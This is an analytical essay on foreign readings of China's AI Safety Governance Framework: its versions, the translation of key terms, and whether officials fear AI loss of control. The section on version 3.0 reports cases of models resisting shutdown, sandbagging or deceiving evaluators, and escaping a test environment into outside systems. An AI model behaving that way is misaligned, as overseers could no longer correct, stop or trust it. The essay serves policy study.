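# How foreign analysts read China's AI Safety Governance Framework on frontier and catastrophic risks

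## What is the framework, and what does it say about catastrophic risk?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a guidance document from Chinese standards officials that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and proposes countermeasures. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Each version came out during the country's annual cybersecurity week with an official English translation. The Chinese title uses the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", and the list of risks is correspondingly broad. It includes leaked personal data, biased algorithms, deepfakes, job losses, AI-assisted weapons-making and AI that escapes human control.

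The last two are what specialists call catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on the scale of mass death or of humans losing control over AI. The weapons involved are usually abbreviated as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in ways people cannot stop or correct. Debate about both risks centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

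### Who issues it, and with what force

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, guided the work on all three versions, and TC260 operates under it. CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, led the drafting of version 2.0 and brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies; Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* includes a translation of the CAC's announcement. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories and universities in that version's acknowledgments. For version 3.0, TC260 itself organised the drafters, including the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support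 Centre, according to the official notice on the state news agency's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

None of the three versions is law. The CAC announced version 2.0 as a "technical document" of TC260, and Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese scholar of AI law, said in a state television interview that appears in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that companies need not comply with version 3.0, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. TC260 also writes technical standards, so a recommendation in the framework may later become a requirement.

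### How the parts fit together

The AI Safety Governance Framework has kept much the same design since 2024. It sets out principles, sorts risks into classes, pairs the risks with technical countermeasures, and adds governance measures and safety guidelines for the people who build, deploy and use AI.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) ends with a table that links each of its 26 risks to remedies. One row covers the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies", where the framework warns that AI could greatly lower the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The table lists two countermeasures for this risk. The first is to cut features open to abuse and keep services within a preset scope, and the second is to improve the tracing of end users to keep AI out of weapons manufacture. The governance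 column gives a single set of measures for all application risks, from deepfakes to weapons: grading AI systems, making services traceable, training safety specialists, educating the public and cooperating internationally. The grading measure includes a proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, but the framework gives no figure for it.

Version 1.0 has two classes of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as opaque reasoning or poisoned training data, and application risks come from its use and misuse. A third class arrived in 2025, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains on behalf of a European project that follows Chinese standards. These are derivative risks, the wider effects of mass adoption on employment, energy, education and ethics. (Geopolitechs credits version 1.0 with all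 three classes, but the 2024 text has only two.)

Version 2.0 also introduced a risk-grading scheme. An assessor considers an AI system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, then assigns one of five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and note that the drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. Version 3.0 has a separate appendix on grading.

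The methods for checking compliance are still partly unsettled. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of assessment: companies evaluate themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators conduct spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre conceded in the same report that routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails still has gaps.

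### The passages on catastrophic risk

The table lists the main changes in three areas. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or making purchases.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One entry about the future, at the end of the list | A sudden leap in intelligence; a new governing principle | Recursive self-improvement; reported cases of models deceiving or disobeying people |
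| Open-weight models | No entry of their own | Flaws that spread downstream; criminals training "malicious models" | Safeguards that users can strip out; no way to repair every copy |
| Agents | No entry | No separate heading | A section and a long appendix |

**Loss of control** is the last of the 26 risks in version 1.0, grouped under "ethical risks" with discrimination and disruption of the "traditional social order". The framework describes it in one sentence. AI might in future acquire outside resources autonomously, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and, in the official English, attempt "to seize control from humans". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) uses a milder verb, "competing" for control, and English versions differ elsewhere too. The table lists only one countermeasure, which is that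 AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure should have efficient emergency controls. It lists the same countermeasure for disruption of the social order. In the guidelines, TC260 also asks users in those sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

The 2025 version keeps this scenario but adds an earlier step. In Reuters's paraphrase, AI could undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. The new version also adds a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, a subject previously covered in the list of risks. Reuters reports that a commentary on the CAC's website tied the principle to threats to human survival and development. China Daily quotes another commentary from the same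 site, by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

Version 2.0 also gives more specific measures. Sheehan and Singer quote an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, the first of which calls for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the drafters propose circuit breakers, which halt a system, and "one-click control". Neither the quoted principle nor the proposal specifies what would count as an extreme situation or who would operate the one-click control.

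The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now has a sentence on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems in a loop that may speed itself up. It says that models and algorithms already learn, optimise and improve themselves in what the official English version calls a "self-accelerating trend", a phrase Thorbecke (2026) highlights in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. The preface states this acceleration as fact, but it leaves open whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control, a question it says calls for "attention and vigilance".

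The first principle, which lists the harms that call for timely action, also changed, though less noticeably. In 2024 it covered threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0 it also covered threats to human survival and development.

The largest change, in the body of the text, is that Version 3.0 now lists model misbehaviour near the front, among the inherent risks, under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations. It still mentions escape from human control among the derivative risks. Version 3.0 says that, to finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. The model may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

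A box beside this entry lists cases from industry reports. Some models, told to shut down, disabled or rewrote the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable evaluation. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems. The box names no company, but the last description fits a July 2026 incident that Thorbecke recounts, in which an OpenAI agent left its evaluation environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes a system harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety test results harder to trust. Version 1.0 included a forecast but no actual cases.

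In these texts, the Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong*, covers more than AI escaping human control. Version 1.0 also uses it for failures of AI in finance, energy or traffic after improper use or an outside attack, and version 3.0 uses it even for a single malfunctioning robot in a warehouse fleet. Counting the phrase is therefore a poor measure of how much the texts discuss the catastrophic sense.

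In the 2025 passage on weapons, the drafters use the term again, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Here it refers to knowledge reaching people who might misuse it. Version 2.0 adds to the 2024 entry by identifying those people as extremist groups and terrorists, and by identifying retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while composing an answer, as a route to the knowledge. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI models inevitably take in knowledge with military uses during training.

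Sheehan and Singer quote a countermeasure from version 2.0 that would keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets. The recommendation is older than their account might suggest, since TC260 made it in almost the same words in 2024. It affects what a model learns in training but does little about what the model can look up afterwards, which is the route the drafters had just added. Radiological weapons, the R in CBRN, appear in neither the 2024 entry nor the 2025 wording that Sheehan and Singer quote; the drafters list missiles instead.

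**Open-weight models.** The 2024 version of the framework treated openness mainly as a way to make the supply chain more secure, and recommended releasing AI technology under open-source terms. The closest it came to a warning was an entry on flaws that pass from a foundation model into products built on it. A year later, when Chinese developers were releasing many open-weight models, version 2.0 included what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. It says that defects in a base model can spread to everything built from it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. Its countermeasure is essentially a call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying".

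In version 3.0, TC260 describes the mechanism more specifically. Users of an open-source model may remove, weaken or bypass its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy once the model is in circulation. The same entry also lists problems with closed models: only the manufacturer designs the safeguards, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users cannot adjust them. TC260 does not say which kind of model is safer.

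Wen describes the attention to agents as the main novelty of version 3.0, and the page counts support this. The appendix on managing agent risks fills fourteen pages of the English half of the document, compared with three for the whole section on derivative risks. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) notes in *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026) that the framework covers an agent's whole life, from design and deployment through planning, tool use and memory to decommissioning.

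Much of this is ordinary security engineering. An agent with excessive permissions may access systems it should not, an attacker may hijack its goals or poison its tools, and someone may corrupt or steal its memory. The entry nearest to catastrophic risk, in the section on cybersecurity, describes an agent with a legitimate task that oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries the attack out. In a severe case, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning. The entry cites research and tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of their test environments. A separate section covers "embodied" AI, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines, where a wrong decision can injure someone.

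### What stands beside these passages

The extracts above are unrepresentative of the framework as a whole, because most entries concern more familiar matters and some concern the interests of the Chinese state.

The framework counts illegal and politically sensitive content among the risks of AI. In version 1.0, the first entry under application risks covers information and content, including threats to "ideological security" and models that output illegal information. Another entry covers "cognitive warfare", the use of fake news and social media bots to interfere in a country's affairs and shape public values. Version 3.0 lists illegal output both as a consequence of bad training data and as the purpose of attacks that trick a model past its guardrails. The entry on these attacks comes directly before the one on models that deceive their evaluators. The two risks have the same rank, although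 one may be a chatbot producing a forbidden sentence and the other a model that hides what it can do.

The framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. In 2024 TC260 warned that "certain countries" use technology barriers and export restrictions to maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain, cutting off chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 repeats the warning with little change. The 2024 version did not object to export controls as such, since it also advised Chinese providers to comply with them when supplying models and algorithms abroad.

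The framework also has diplomatic aims. Version 1.0 opens with the aim of implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government proposal. It recommends an AI governance institution within the United Nations framework and more say for developing countries. Version 3.0 names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for agreeing on rules.

Version 1.0 of the framework (2024) lists "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" second on its first page of principles, just ahead of preventing risks, which it calls the "starting point and ultimate goal". Version 3.0 (2026) keeps both. It makes innovation the "first priority" and provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised spaces in which developers of new technologies can make mistakes and correct them. The opening of version 1.0 includes a line about safeguarding national sovereignty that is absent from the matching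 paragraph of version 3.0. That paragraph adds a call for active research into norms everyone can agree on for dealing with catastrophic risks, in the same sentence that makes innovation the first priority.

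## Which English texts do foreign analysts use, and does translation change the meaning?

Foreign analysts can use an English text of the framework supplied by the Chinese side. Geopolitechs links to the CAC's announcements of versions 1.0 and 2.0, each with the full English text attached. SESEC notes that version 2.0 is a single bilingual file with the English at the back. TC260 laid out version 3.0 the same way, with 48 pages of Chinese followed by English up to page 130. When SESEC reprinted version 1.0 for European readers, it added a disclaimer that the English was TC260's own.

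The framework was available to English readers without the delay common to most Chinese policy, which reaches them later through outside translators. One of the main translators is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) lists five documents with the dates of the Chinese originals and the translations. The gaps range from five weeks to nineteen months.

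### What the outside translators have published

None of the three best-known translators of Chinese AI policy appears to have made its own translation of the framework.

DigiChina, a Stanford-based project that studies Chinese technology policy from primary sources, translated China's 2017 AI development plan in full. Analysts still rely on that translation. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with extinction risk from AI, cites it in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina seems to have no comparable translation of the framework.

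CSET has concentrated on the technical standards around the framework, and its 2025 list does not include the framework itself. Its AGORA database of AI laws and policies has a plain-text copy of the official English version, filed as TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The editors flag the document as especially important, but they label their copy unofficial and warn that it may omit tables, such as the one that pairs risks with remedies. AGORA also lists the document as "enacted", which suits a law better than voluntary guidance. The database does not seem to have entries for versions 2.0 and 3.0.

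ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI. Its closest translation to the framework is *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which covers the first half of a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The framework itself comes from TC260, which answers to the CAC. The CAICT report is therefore evidence about the wider official debate but cannot replace the framework's text.

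Foreign readers still need translators mostly for the material around the framework. Geopolitechs, for example, translated the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer translated a few lines from a Chinese expert's commentary on it. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published an English briefing on version 3.0 in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, in the month of release.

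An official translation can still mislead, and foreign writers do not always keep to its wording. Three terms cause most of the trouble.

### *Anquan*: safety, security or both

The Chinese title is 人工智能安全治理框架, literally "artificial intelligence *anquan* governance framework". TC260 translates *anquan* (安全) as "safety". Sheehan and Singer do too, and say that the official English translation of version 2.0 uses "safety" throughout. They add in a note that the Chinese word often blurs together the extreme risks that foreigners discuss under "AI safety", cybersecurity, and the policing of political content.

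The official English of version 1.0 was less uniform. In one sentence on AI-generated content, TC260 wrote of the "safety" of citizens' lives and property but of national and ideological "security". Chinese ordinarily uses *anquan* for all three. The statement of principles also switches between the two English words. In the Chinese of version 3.0, the drafters ask for equal weight on development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重) and then for the prevention of AI *anquan* risks (人工智能安全风险). The English of version 1.0 contains both phrases, with "security" in the first and "safety" in the second. An English reader therefore sees two subjects, the security of the state and the safety of a technology, although the Chinese uses the same word for both.

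Some foreign summaries use "security" instead of "safety" in the framework's title. The American law firm Haynes Boone does so in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. *China* (2024), a news item from the regulatory information service DataGuidance, uses "safety" in its headline but "Security" in the title it gives in the text. *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, from CADE, a digital-policy project for civil society groups, also calls the non-binding document a "set of rules". The line "ChatGPT said:" appears under CADE's headline, so a chatbot probably wrote at least some of the summary.

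The choice between "safety" and "security" affects more than the title. In Geopolitechs' version, the CAC hopes for a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, while CADE's version has "secure, trustworthy, and controllable". In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry out version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer call it the "AI Safety Standards System", but SESEC's notice is titled *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System*. SESEC also calls the framework's first class of risks "intrinsic security risks", which suggests hacking and theft. The official English is "inherent safety risks", and the class includes discrimination, made-up answers and reasoning that nobody can explain, as well as attacks and stolen models.

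CSET's translators use "safety" for preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and "security" for preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. They explain this rule in a note to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. They judged that the standard was mainly about safety in this sense and put the word in its title, although the Chinese authors' own English title has "security". Within the text the translators switch between the two words as needed, so that developers must meet "safety" requirements for a model's output but carry out "security" audits of its code.

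This rule does not give the framework a single correct title. AI escaping human control would count as a safety problem, while data poisoning and terrorists using a chatbot to design a weapon would count as security problems. Politically forbidden output fits neither category well. CSET describes an earlier draft of the same standard as aimed primarily at content the Communist Party finds objectionable, and the translated title uses "safety" for that aim too.

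ChinAI's "safety/security" preserves the ambiguity of the Chinese term but makes the text somewhat harder to read. Ding does not use it everywhere. The headline of a later issue, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, has only "safety", while the translated report inside it is about "AI Safety/Security". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, also uses "safety/security" when it translates the titles of Chinese sources.

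Some critics think the word "safety" makes the Chinese position look better than it is. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, from an Australian security think tank, reports research finding that Beijing's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime first. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Sheehan's earlier observation that when the Party speaks of AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it has historically meant mainly national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. The CAC's "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" closely resembles that phrase, and a foreign reader could easily take "controllable" to mean that a model obeys its operators.

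The critics are right that the English title alone is weak evidence of a shared concern. But using "Security" in the title would mislead readers in the other direction, because the framework also has entries on malfunction and on models that deceive their testers, which have little to do with protecting the regime. For any particular risk, the framework's entry is a better guide than the title.

### *Shikong*: what is out of control?

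The second term is *shikong* (失控), usually translated as "loss of control". It has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI either, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li Qiang, the military-law scholar who wrote it, proposes that control is lost when a system fails to operate as humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first half of this definition is broad enough to cover an ordinary malfunction.

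Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. Under "overall control", the state supports the group and helps to organise or plan its operations. Under "effective control", it must have ordered the particular acts in question. The choice of test would matter a good deal for AI, because a company that sets an agent's task and limits but does not direct each step might have overall control of the agent without having effective control.

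The glossary prints passages from version 2.0 in Chinese and English. Its English text of the weapons entry matches the official wording that Sheehan and Singer quote.

| Chinese in version 2.0 | English in the glossary | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 核生化导武器知识、能力**失控** | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons | People obtaining weapons expertise |
| 脱离人类控制 | "loss of human control" | AI escaping its human controllers |
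| 威胁人类生存发展的**失控**风险 | "uncontrolled risks" that could threaten humanity's survival | The danger named in the new governing principle |
| 人工智能**失控**事件 | "incidents where AI loses control" | Incidents of an unspecified kind |

In the Chinese headings, the drafters use *shikong* for weapons knowledge and 脱离人类控制 ("breaking away from human control") for AI that escapes. The English text uses "loss of control" or "loss of human control" for both, so counts of the English phrase overstate the attention to runaway AI by including the weapons passage. The measures also put both risks under one label. Under a heading about international consensus on "loss-of-control AI risks", the first step is tighter control over who uses AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work, which addresses human misuse. Testing whether a model itself might get out of control comes only later in the glossary's summary.

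A count can also miss relevant passages. In the governing principle that mentions threats to human survival, the English translates 失控风险 (*shikong fengxian*) as "uncontrolled risks". "Risks of losing control" would be closer, since an "uncontrolled risk" could be almost any risk that nobody has managed yet. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang 2025), a China Daily article, uses "runaway risks" when paraphrasing an expert's account of the same principle. In version 3.0, the entry on model misbehaviour (行为偏离预期, "behaviour departs from expectations") does not contain *shikong*, but the principle on control does, with the example of agents whose behaviour gets out of control.

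Smaller differences change how firm a statement sounds. The Chinese passage on the leap in intelligence that might precede an escape begins with 不排除 ("it cannot be ruled out"), but the English has only "may". Jiang keeps the hedge with "it cannot be excluded". Elsewhere, the glossary's English has developers who "will be required" to test regularly for a potential loss of control, whereas its Chinese has 开发者定期进行测试, "developers regularly conduct tests". Someone reading only the English might mistake this for a legal duty, which a voluntary framework cannot impose. In the weapons passage, the glossary mistakenly prints "Without insufficient management" for a phrase that means "if not effectively controlled".

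### "Secondary" or "derivative" risks

The third problem is that the official English text of version 3.0 uses two names for the framework's third class of risks. The Chinese table of contents uses 衍生安全风险 throughout. In the English table of contents, TC260 calls the class "secondary safety risks" in section 2.3, which describes the risks, and "derivative safety risks" in section 3.3, which gives the countermeasures.

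*Yansheng* (衍生) means growing out of something else, and Chinese also uses the word for financial derivatives. "Derivative" is therefore the closer translation, and SESEC, Geopolitechs and Jiang all use it for this class in version 2.0. "Secondary" can mean the same thing, but it can also mean "less important". That would matter here because the drafters put AI escaping human control in this class. A foreign reader could conclude that Chinese officials consider this risk less important or, going by section numbers alone, that sections 2.3 and 3.3 cover different risks.

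The Chinese text supports neither conclusion. The drafters sort risks into the three classes by source and handle severity separately, in the appendix on grading. The inconsistency looks like careless editing, since the same contents list also has "managment" for "management".

### Who is the English for?

TC260 chose to publish English translations of the framework promptly. It did not have to, and CSET reports that China's standards body has often held back the full text of new generative AI standards for months, even in Chinese. The preface to version 1.0 names governments and international organisations first among the groups whose consensus it seeks. SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* describes that version as a neutral toolbox, well suited to adoption abroad.

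The CAC attached the bilingual files to announcements on its own Chinese website, and the English comes second in them. Ministries and developers in China do not need an English version, so the translation shows that the committee also wanted foreign readers. It does not show whether the drafters had those readers in mind when they wrote the passages on catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer argue that if the main audience is foreign, the framework is primarily a piece of diplomacy. If it is domestic, they argue, the text is much more likely to reflect what Chinese officials and their advisers really think about these risks.

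## Does the framework show that Chinese officials fear losing control of AI?

The framework shows what its drafters were willing to publish under their committee's name. To conclude from it that Chinese officials fear losing control of AI, a reader has to assume that the drafters meant what they wrote, and that the CAC and the country's leaders agree with them. Foreign analysts mostly differ over which of these assumptions to accept. A month before version 1.0 came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared foreign researchers' concern about extreme risks.

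### A roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy

Sheehan and Singer base much of their answer on whether the drafters were writing for foreigners, and they find evidence on both sides. The official English text, the link to the Global AI Governance Initiative and the calls for some international cooperation, such as sharing information about new AI threats, suggest that they were.

Sheehan and Singer see stronger evidence that the framework is aimed at a domestic audience. Some of the standards that TC260 planned for carrying out version 1.0 have since taken effect. Version 2.0 came out during the CAC's cybersecurity week, "a thoroughly domestic event", although the United Nations General Assembly met only a week later. At the UN, China instead presented an initiative inviting other countries to copy its plan for spreading AI through the economy. They conclude that the framework is mainly a roadmap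 for Chinese ministries and standards bodies. Abroad, it lets China lead by example, but it is not preparation for any particular agreement.

The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention deal with labelling AI-generated content, so they show that Chinese officials use the framework, but not that anyone uses its passages on loss of control. A committee could write the entries on human survival largely for foreigners even if it wrote those on labelling for Chinese companies.

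The timing of version 3.0 is even weaker evidence of a diplomatic motive. TC260 released it shortly before talks with the United States in which, The Straits Times reported, AI would feature prominently, but the earlier versions had come out in the same week of the year. The official notice on 新华网 again links those versions to the Global AI Governance Initiative, so the evidence about the framework's intended audience remains about as mixed as it was in 2025.

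Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks without ranking them, so Sheehan and Singer also look to China's binding rules for the Communist Party's priorities. Control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for those rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and Sheehan and Singer expect this to continue. They still read the added attention to open-weight models, CBRN weapons and loss of control as a real attempt to think ahead about large-scale risks. Overall, they judge that China weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", but that by working through technical details Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic.

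Listing loss of control is weak evidence that officials fear it, because the list is unranked and adding a risk does not move any other down. Alex Colville made a similar point about version 1.0 in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). He called the scenario of AI seizing control "the final flourish on a lengthy list" and described the framework as a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", for how the authorities want industry to think. The objection is weaker for version 3.0, which puts deceptive and disobedient models near the front and describes reported cases.

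### "On the table", but undecided

Sheehan was more tentative in May 2026, when he spoke with Julian Gewirtz, a former senior China official at the US National Security Council, on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Sheehan had asked people involved what the new passages in version 2.0 on misuse and loss of control revealed about policy. They replied that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. Sheehan said the Chinese government had "essentially put it on the table" as a topic to think through, but "they haven't made up their mind".

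This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on interpreting the text. But it comes second-hand from people Sheehan does not name, and it dates from around September 2025. If the account is right, officials are still making up their minds, which counts against both the reading that they already fear losing control of AI and the reading that they are only pretending to.

Sheehan was describing official thinking before Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release because hackers could exploit it. He did not know how the Party had reacted to it. Some of his contacts said Chinese officials saw it as one more cybersecurity problem, while others found them "pretty shook".

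Sheehan also suggested why content control is so prominent. He says the Party handles a new technology in three phases, "control, harness, govern". It first secures its hold over speech, then spreads the technology through the economy, and only then addresses wider harms. For AI, the first phase ran from 2021 to 2023 and the last is just beginning. If he is right, the early content rules show what the Party addressed first and are weaker evidence of what officials will care about later. But the pattern doesn't imply that loss of control comes next. The first rules of the new phase concern human-like chatbots and addiction, and Sheehan expects attention to jobs as well as security.

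The two guests disagreed about weapons. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons because they feel less threatened by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz thought this was wrong. He described the leadership under Xi Jinping as intensely focused on worst-case scenarios and attributed its relative calm to assumptions about what AI can do, which may be changing. If he is right, weapons, now one entry in the framework's list, could become a priority quite quickly as models grow more capable.

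### Concordia AI's reading from Beijing

Concordia AI takes part in Chinese policy events but writes for foreign readers and works with foreign researchers and governments, so it has some reason to present Chinese concern as real. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, has argued to foreign audiences that the concern is real. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast episode with him, says China has national standards that "explicitly address catastrophic risks including loss of control".

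Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, is more guarded. Issue 17 credited version 1.0 of the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", citing biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that becomes uncontrollable. It added that the technical measures "largely lack provisions" for those risks, although it saw some value in the calls for explainability research and for sharing information about incidents. Issue 21 reported that China's first national AI security standards addressed current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

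On ChinaTalk, Sheehan remembered version 1.0 as "very light" on such topics. The two descriptions are compatible, because version 1.0 names the risks but gives little detail about them. Its thin countermeasures are better evidence of whether officials were afraid than its naming of the risks, since worried officials would presumably want something done. But officials might also have had little to propose in 2024, when researchers elsewhere had few tested remedies either.

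A week after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data incidents and cyberattacks, and grade each by severity. In issue 23 of AI Safety in China, Concordia found that the guidelines briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks but not loss of control, although the committee had proposed circuit breakers in the framework for such "extreme situations". Concordia still expects the guidelines' reporting channels and response teams to build capacity that officials could later apply to frontier risks.

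Concordia was giving loss of control more prominence by the time version 3.0 came out in September. On 10 September, AI Safety in China ran a headline saying that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. Brief 29, on version 3.0, followed on 23 September under the title "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". The title links the framework to a diplomatic meeting, although Sheehan and Singer consider the document mainly domestic.

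### The sceptical readings

Patrick Zhang of Geopolitechs is one of the few sceptics who write about the framework itself. When version 2.0 came out, he observed that academics still debated AI governance intensely but that much of this debate seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". The CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules, and in his account the annual updates to the framework let the agency keep its influence anyway. An agency with that motive would want to cover every new risk, whether or not its leaders were worried about it.

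However, Zhang's remark is about academic debate in general, and in the same article he calls version 2.0 an "instruction manual" that goes well beyond the declarations of version 1.0. Some experts also have access to China's top leaders. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference of losing control of AI through recursive self-improvement. Someone who believes in the risk had therefore briefed the leaders, but his warning doesn't show that he raised it with them or that they agreed.

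The framework may also reflect the views of its drafters rather than those of the leadership. Concordia drew this distinction about the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In November 2025 an expert committee there published a report on AI risks to "even human survival", with proposals for suspending dangerous experiments, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. AI Safety in China concluded that experts, and not yet the top political leadership, were driving the discussion of frontier risk. The framework has a similar mix of authors, and Sheehan and Singer are careful to describe it as the thinking of China's "AI policy community". Until mid-2026 this was probably the best argument against reading leaders' fears into the text.

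Other sceptics, writing about Chinese AI policy in general, argue mainly that "control" means the Party's control. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), Yaqiu Wang argues that ideological control and regime security are core to what Beijing means by AI safety. She points out that the law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and that the state censors some public criticism of AI. Sacha Halter similarly argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, that the Party worries above all about its control over the political process.

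Halter analyses an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which a CAC outlet published the day before version 3.0 came out. According to The Straits Times, Chen warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That passage is about a foreign model being used against China, rather than a model that nobody controls.

These arguments explain much of the framework, including its entries on ideology, but they explain less about its entries on deceptive models. Sheehan and Singer list among the Party's fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control", so a government preoccupied with its own power has a selfish reason to take that risk seriously. Human control and Party control differ when AI obeys the authorities but harms other people, which a regime concerned only with its own position would not see as a loss of control.

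The last sceptical argument is that safety language serves diplomacy. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who expect Beijing to use safety talks as "performative cover" for objecting to export controls. Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation at the only round of US–China AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as "low". Gewirtz, who worked on the American side, recalls that Beijing at first gave the subject a "cold shoulder" and became more receptive partly because it saw little downside.

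None of these critics is discussing the framework, but it gives them some support by listing foreign export controls among the risks of AI. Still, officials could have both a diplomatic motive and a real concern about AI. ChinaFile also says that China has grown more attentive to AI risks as the technology has advanced. And a government that wanted only to reassure foreigners could have stopped at general principles, but the framework includes a long appendix on managing agents.

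### Evidence from outside the framework

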